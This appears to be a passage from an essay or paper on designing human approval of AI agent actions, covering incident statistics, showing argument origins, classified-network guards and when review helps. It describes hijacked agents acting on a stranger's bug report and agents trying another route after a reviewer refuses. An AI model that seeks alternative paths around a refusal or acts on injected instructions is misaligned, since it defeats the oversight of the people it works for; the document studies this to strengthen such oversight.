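A reviewer who sees the exact call may still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear (some reports fall in both groups). For a script, the harness would have to show what the code does and make sure that nobody changes it between the approval and the run.

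The prompt should also show where each argument came from. A request to add eve99 to the release list might state that the account name appears only in a stranger's bug report and that the maintainer never mentioned it. The maintainer could then decide without searching the history. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing labels and origins for this reason, but leave the design of such prompts to later work. Li and colleagues found that alerts work best when checking is easy, which gives some reason to expect this to help.

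*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a refusal, so a hijacked agent may try a different request when a reviewer refuses the first. If the reviewer had an independent 90% chance of catching each bad request, an attacker who got seven attempts would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one through. The harness should count refusals and stop the task after a few.

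### Review between classified networks

Governments have a related problem when they move documents between networks with different levels of secrecy. Systems called guards inspect everything that crosses the boundary, and some transfers also need a person's approval. When a document leaves a secret network, the reviewer decides whether the people on the other side may see its contents. Software also checks the file, because deleted text and hidden data may not appear on the reviewer's screen.

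This reviewer has an easier question to answer than the maintainer does, because written rules specify what counts as secret and the reviewer can check each paragraph against them. The maintainer has no such rules for judging whether a stranger has described a crash correctly.

A handoff from a bug report moves information from a less trusted place to a more trusted one, as does transferring a file into a protected network. Much of the protection for those files comes from converting them into a simpler format. A person can judge whether a document seems relevant, but reading it won't reveal a malformed image that attacks the program displaying it. For agent handoffs, software should likewise remove whatever a person can't see, and a reviewer should then answer a narrow question using a written standard.

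### What a person knows that the text doesn't

Human review is useful mainly because people know things no model can find in the context. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% stepped in over a risky or destructive command. The first two reasons depend on what the developer wanted, which may never have been written down.

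Outside knowledge can also let a reviewer tell genuine records from forged ones more reliably than the text alone allows. For example, a tenant who receives a notice with a new account number can phone the landlord to check it. The tenant has to use a phone number they already had, because the attacker may have supplied the one in the notice.

Nobody can make such a call for every action an agent takes. It is practical for rare actions where mistakes would be harmful, such as the first payment to a new account or the addition of a name to the release list. For the dozens of small edits in between, a fixed policy and automated tests protect better than a person clicking "approve".
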